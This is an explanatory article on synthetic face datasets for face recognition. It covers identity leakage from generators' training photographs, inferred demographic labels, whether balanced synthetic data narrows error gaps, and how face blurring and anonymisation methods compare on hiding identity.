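Synthetic faces may be good enough for choosing between face recognition networks. *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) tested 24 networks on 12 synthetic datasets and seven real benchmarks. The two best synthetic datasets ranked the networks about as consistently with the real benchmarks as the real benchmarks did with each other. But an airport could not use these rankings to estimate how many travellers its gates will turn away.

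### Whether synthetic faces expose real people

Most synthetic face datasets are meant to protect privacy but depend on photographs of people who were never asked for consent. *Not All Similarity Is Leakage* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2026) examined nine synthetic datasets, and all their generators were trained on FFHQ, CASIA-WebFace or a similar collection. The recognition networks that supply the embeddings were usually trained on scraped faces too. The original photographs no longer circulate with the dataset, which is a gain, but the people photographed still cannot withdraw.

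A generated face may look so much like a training subject that it is effectively a picture of that person. Researchers call this identity leakage. They check for it by comparing embeddings to find the real face most similar to each synthetic one.

SynthFaces scores 0.741 on such a test, which averages the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between each invented person and the nearest real person in the training data. The average similarity is therefore about 0.26, which is low compared with the 0.57 from simply blending real embeddings. However, a few copies would barely change the average. If 150 of 15,000 invented people were near-copies with a similarity of 0.9, the score would fall only from 0.741 to about 0.735.

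Karpukhin and colleagues write that they "do not claim a formal privacy guarantee", because ID-Flow learned from embeddings of real people. Such a guarantee is a proven limit on how much any one person's data can affect the output. They nevertheless mark SynthFaces as private in their comparison of datasets. They also seem to have compared its synthetic people only with the roughly 50,000 embeddings that ID-Flow learned from, not with the millions of pictures used to train Arc2Face.

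Inspecting the most similar pairs by eye can find copies that an average hides. *Unveiling Synthetic Faces* (Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel, 2024) compared every picture in six synthetic datasets with every picture in the matching training data, then inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs for each dataset. All six contained faces that several observers agreed were training subjects, sometimes in a new pose or light. In DCFace, such faces appeared among the top 100 pairs, even though the dataset had already been filtered to remove pictures too similar to real ones. The study shows that leakage happens but does not measure how often. It also left out pictures of children, because neither software nor people can reliably tell young children apart.

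Counting every pair above a recognition threshold as a leak is nearly meaningless. At a threshold with a false match rate of one in 1,000, a face compared with CASIA-WebFace's 494,000 pictures would match about 494 of them by chance. In the 2026 study, at least 99.9% of the pictures in each synthetic dataset counted as leaked from CASIA-WebFace, even when the generator had not been trained on it. The count also depends heavily on the recognition network. Measured leakage from CelebA into a dataset called HyperFace was 0.3% with one network and 97.4% with another.

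Instead, Borsukiewicz and colleagues ask whether synthetic faces are closer to real people than real people are to each other. They record each synthetic face's similarity to its nearest real face, and each real face's similarity to the nearest picture of somebody else. Their score, Scaled Overlap, is the percentage chance that a randomly chosen synthetic face has the higher value:

$$SO = 100\int_{-1}^{1} f_S(x)\,F_R(x)\,dx$$

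Here $f_S$ is the distribution of the synthetic values and $F_R(x)$ is the share of real values below $x$. If the synthetic values are 0.35, 0.45, 0.55 and 0.70 and the real ones are 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, the synthetic value is higher in 10 of the 16 possible pairs, so the score is 62.5. A score of 50 means synthetic faces are no closer to real people than strangers are to each other.

When the team compared people instead of single pictures, three of the nine datasets scored above 50: IDNet (57.1), SFace2 (68.5) and CemiFace (93.3). In CemiFace, five of the 55 pictures of each "synthetic" person were copies of a real photograph from WebFace4M. Without the copies, CemiFace still scored 89, so the generated pictures leaked as well.

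The 2025 review, by several of the same researchers, had recommended CemiFace for training. Its leakage check covered only CASIA-WebFace, but the copied photographs came from elsewhere. Researchers can easily miss a leak if they don't compare a dataset with everything its generator and embedding network were trained on, and the makers of many recent generators don't disclose their training data.

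A dataset with a low Scaled Overlap can still contain copies of real photographs. If 1% of a dataset that otherwise scores 20 were exact copies, the score would rise only to about 21. For most synthetic pictures, though, the ten closest real photographs showed six to eight different people. A face that slightly resembles several strangers does little to expose any of them, and it has no name attached. The risk is concentrated in the few pictures that closely resemble one person.

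### Who decides the ethnicity of an invented person

Invented people can't report how they identify, so every demographic label on a synthetic face is perceived or inferred. The labels in SynthFaces derive from the FairFace classifier, so the dataset is balanced only according to that classifier's predictions.

*Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) checked such classifiers on 1,832 generated faces. The researchers asked image generators for groups such as three Black women and treated the request as the true label. FairFace and CLIP agreed with the request about race 95–96% of the time, and another classifier, DeepFace, agreed 88% of the time. These rates are higher than one would expect for photographs of real people, because a generator asked for a Black woman probably draws a typical example. Khan and Fu found that classifiers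 agree most about people who fit a stereotype.

Image generators don't produce balanced faces by default. *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?* (2026) found that when prompts did not mention demographics, all the generators it tested produced too many people under 40, and most produced too many who looked White. The exception, Hunyuan, produced about 90% Asian faces.

Karpukhin and colleagues measure balance by the distance from a perfectly even split, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

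$$D = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \ln(K p_i)$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of faces in category $i$ and $K$ is the number of categories. An even split scores 0. SynthFaces scores 0.048 on average across age, race and gender, and FFHQ scores 0.449. With only two groups, these scores would correspond to splits of about 65 to 35 and 93 to 7.

The balance was almost perfect before the team filtered the pictures. Filtering made the age groups in particular less even, because the team had to discard many synthetic faces that were too similar to each other. This happened most in combinations of age and race that were rare among the real faces. A generator can produce any number of faces from a group that was rare in its training data, but they will vary less than the faces of real members of that group.

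### Whether balanced synthetic faces narrow error gaps

On one measure of fairness, a model trained on SynthFaces did better than models trained on two other synthetic datasets. The measure is each group's false non-match rate divided by the overall rate, with one threshold for everyone, so a value of 1 means that a group is wrongly rejected at the average rate. On Balanced Faces in the Wild, a test set of real people, the worst-off group had a ratio of 1.011 with the SynthFaces model, against 1.057 and 1.101 with the other two.

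But a high overall error rate limits how far the ratio of a group's error rate to the overall rate can rise. If a system rejects 90% of genuine pairs overall, no group's ratio can exceed 1.11, even if the system rejects every pair from that group. A system that rejects 1% overall and 2% of one group would have a ratio of 2. Since the SynthFaces model reached only 76.4% average accuracy, its near-equal ratios may mostly mean that it performs poorly for every group.

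*VariFace* (Yeung, Teramoto and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence because it compares synthetic faces with real training data. The Sony team trained a generator on CASIA-WebFace and used it to create equal numbers of fictional people by race and gender. They used CLIP to predict labels for the real faces, then replaced each prediction with the most common one among the 50 most similar faces. The table shows accuracy on Racial Faces in the Wild, and its WebFace4M row comes from the 2025 review.

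| Training data | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CASIA-WebFace, real, 0.49 million | 88.22% | 86.97% | 94.48% | 89.78% | 7.51 |
| VariFace without balancing, 0.5 million | 86.50% | 83.65% | 93.55% | 89.12% | 9.90 |
| VariFace, 0.5 million | 88.95% | 87.33% | 92.95% | 89.88% | 5.62 |
| VariFace, 6 million | 93.63% | 91.80% | 95.90% | 93.32% | 4.10 |
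| WebFace4M, real, 4 million | 97.63% | 97.10% | 98.98% | 97.72% | 1.88 |

The synthetic data narrowed the gap between groups only when it was balanced. Otherwise, the gap was wider than with real data. When the balanced set was the same size as CASIA-WebFace, most of the narrowing came from a 1.5-point drop on Caucasian faces, while the other groups gained less than one point each. With 6 million pictures, every group did better than with CASIA-WebFace.

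Even so, WebFace4M, a scraped dataset, gave higher accuracy for every group and a smaller gap between groups. Developers who give up scraped data currently make their software less accurate for everyone, including African and Asian people. VariFace is also not publicly available, and the public synthetic datasets perform less well. Wu and colleagues found larger demographic gaps in models trained on synthetic faces than in those trained on real ones. In the 2025 review, models trained on synthetic data were usually least accurate on African faces, while those trained on real data were least accurate on Asian faces.

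### Blurring faces in real photographs

Altering photographs works best when the people in them are incidental. In 2021, Kaiyu Yang, Olga Russakovsky and colleagues blurred the faces in ImageNet, a collection of photographs, sorted by object, that researchers use to train and test image classifiers. About 17% of the pictures contained a face. Blurring lowered classifiers' overall accuracy by at most about one percentage point, though the loss was larger for objects that people hold or wear near their faces, such as harmonicas and masks. Networks trained on the blurred pictures did as well as networks trained on the originals when the team adapted them to other tasks.

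Blurring removes facial detail but leaves the body, clothes and surroundings, and it works only on faces that a person or program has found. A light blur can also leave enough information for software to identify the person. In 2016, Richard McPherson and colleagues trained neural networks on blurred and pixelated faces, and the networks could often pick the right person from a known group.

### Changing faces so that software does not recognise them

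Other methods are meant to hide a person's identity while keeping the face usable, with its expression or gaze intact. Wei and colleagues compared 12 of these methods on the test set they had assembled from scraped collections. Some mislead recognition networks by changing the pixels slightly, while others replace or repaint the face or add artificial make-up. The researchers measured how often three recognition networks still matched an altered face to its original, at a false match rate of one in 1,000.

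| Method | Change to the face | Faces no longer matched | Visible traits kept | Pulse signal kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIP-IM | Faint pixel changes meant to fool unfamiliar networks too | 93–96% | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| CIAGAN | A generated replacement face | 93–96% | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| MI-FGSM | Faint pixel changes, an older method | 8% | 0.93 | 0.47 |
| WeakenDiff | A face repainted by a generator | Under 1% | 0.83 | 0.19 |
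| Adv-Makeup | Artificial make-up around the eyes | None | 0.96 | 0.93 |

The last two columns show how closely software's readings of the altered face match its readings of the original, where 1 means identical. Visible traits are age, gender, ethnicity, expression and the position of facial features. The pulse signal is the tiny change in skin colour with each heartbeat, which some medical software uses to estimate heart rate from video.

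Only three of the 12 methods hid most faces, and two of them hid none. To combine hiding and usefulness, Wei and colleagues take the harmonic mean of five scores, for privacy, picture quality, visible traits, fine movements such as gaze, and pulse:

$$\text{HiFD} = \frac{5}{\frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{U_1}+\frac{1}{U_2}+\frac{1}{U_3}}$$

One very low score pulls down a method's total. Adv-Makeup keeps nearly everything, but its total is 0.06 because its privacy score is 0.012. TIP-IM has the highest total, 0.61, and no other method exceeds 0.51.

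The test is strict in one respect, because it compares each altered picture with its own original. Somebody searching for a person would usually have a different photograph, which is harder to match. In other respects, the figures may overstate how well the methods work. TIP-IM hides a person from software, but its changes are so faint that a friend would still recognise the face. This protection may also wear off after a photograph is published. DiffAM was designed to fool four older networks and did poorly against the newer ones in this test.

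Altered photographs are of little use for training or auditing face recognition software, because these methods try to remove the identity it relies on. They could be used for software that estimates age, gaze or expression, but an auditor would have to check the demographic labels again. For CIAGAN's replacement faces, agreement with the original on ethnicity was only 0.29, so the original label may not fit the new face.
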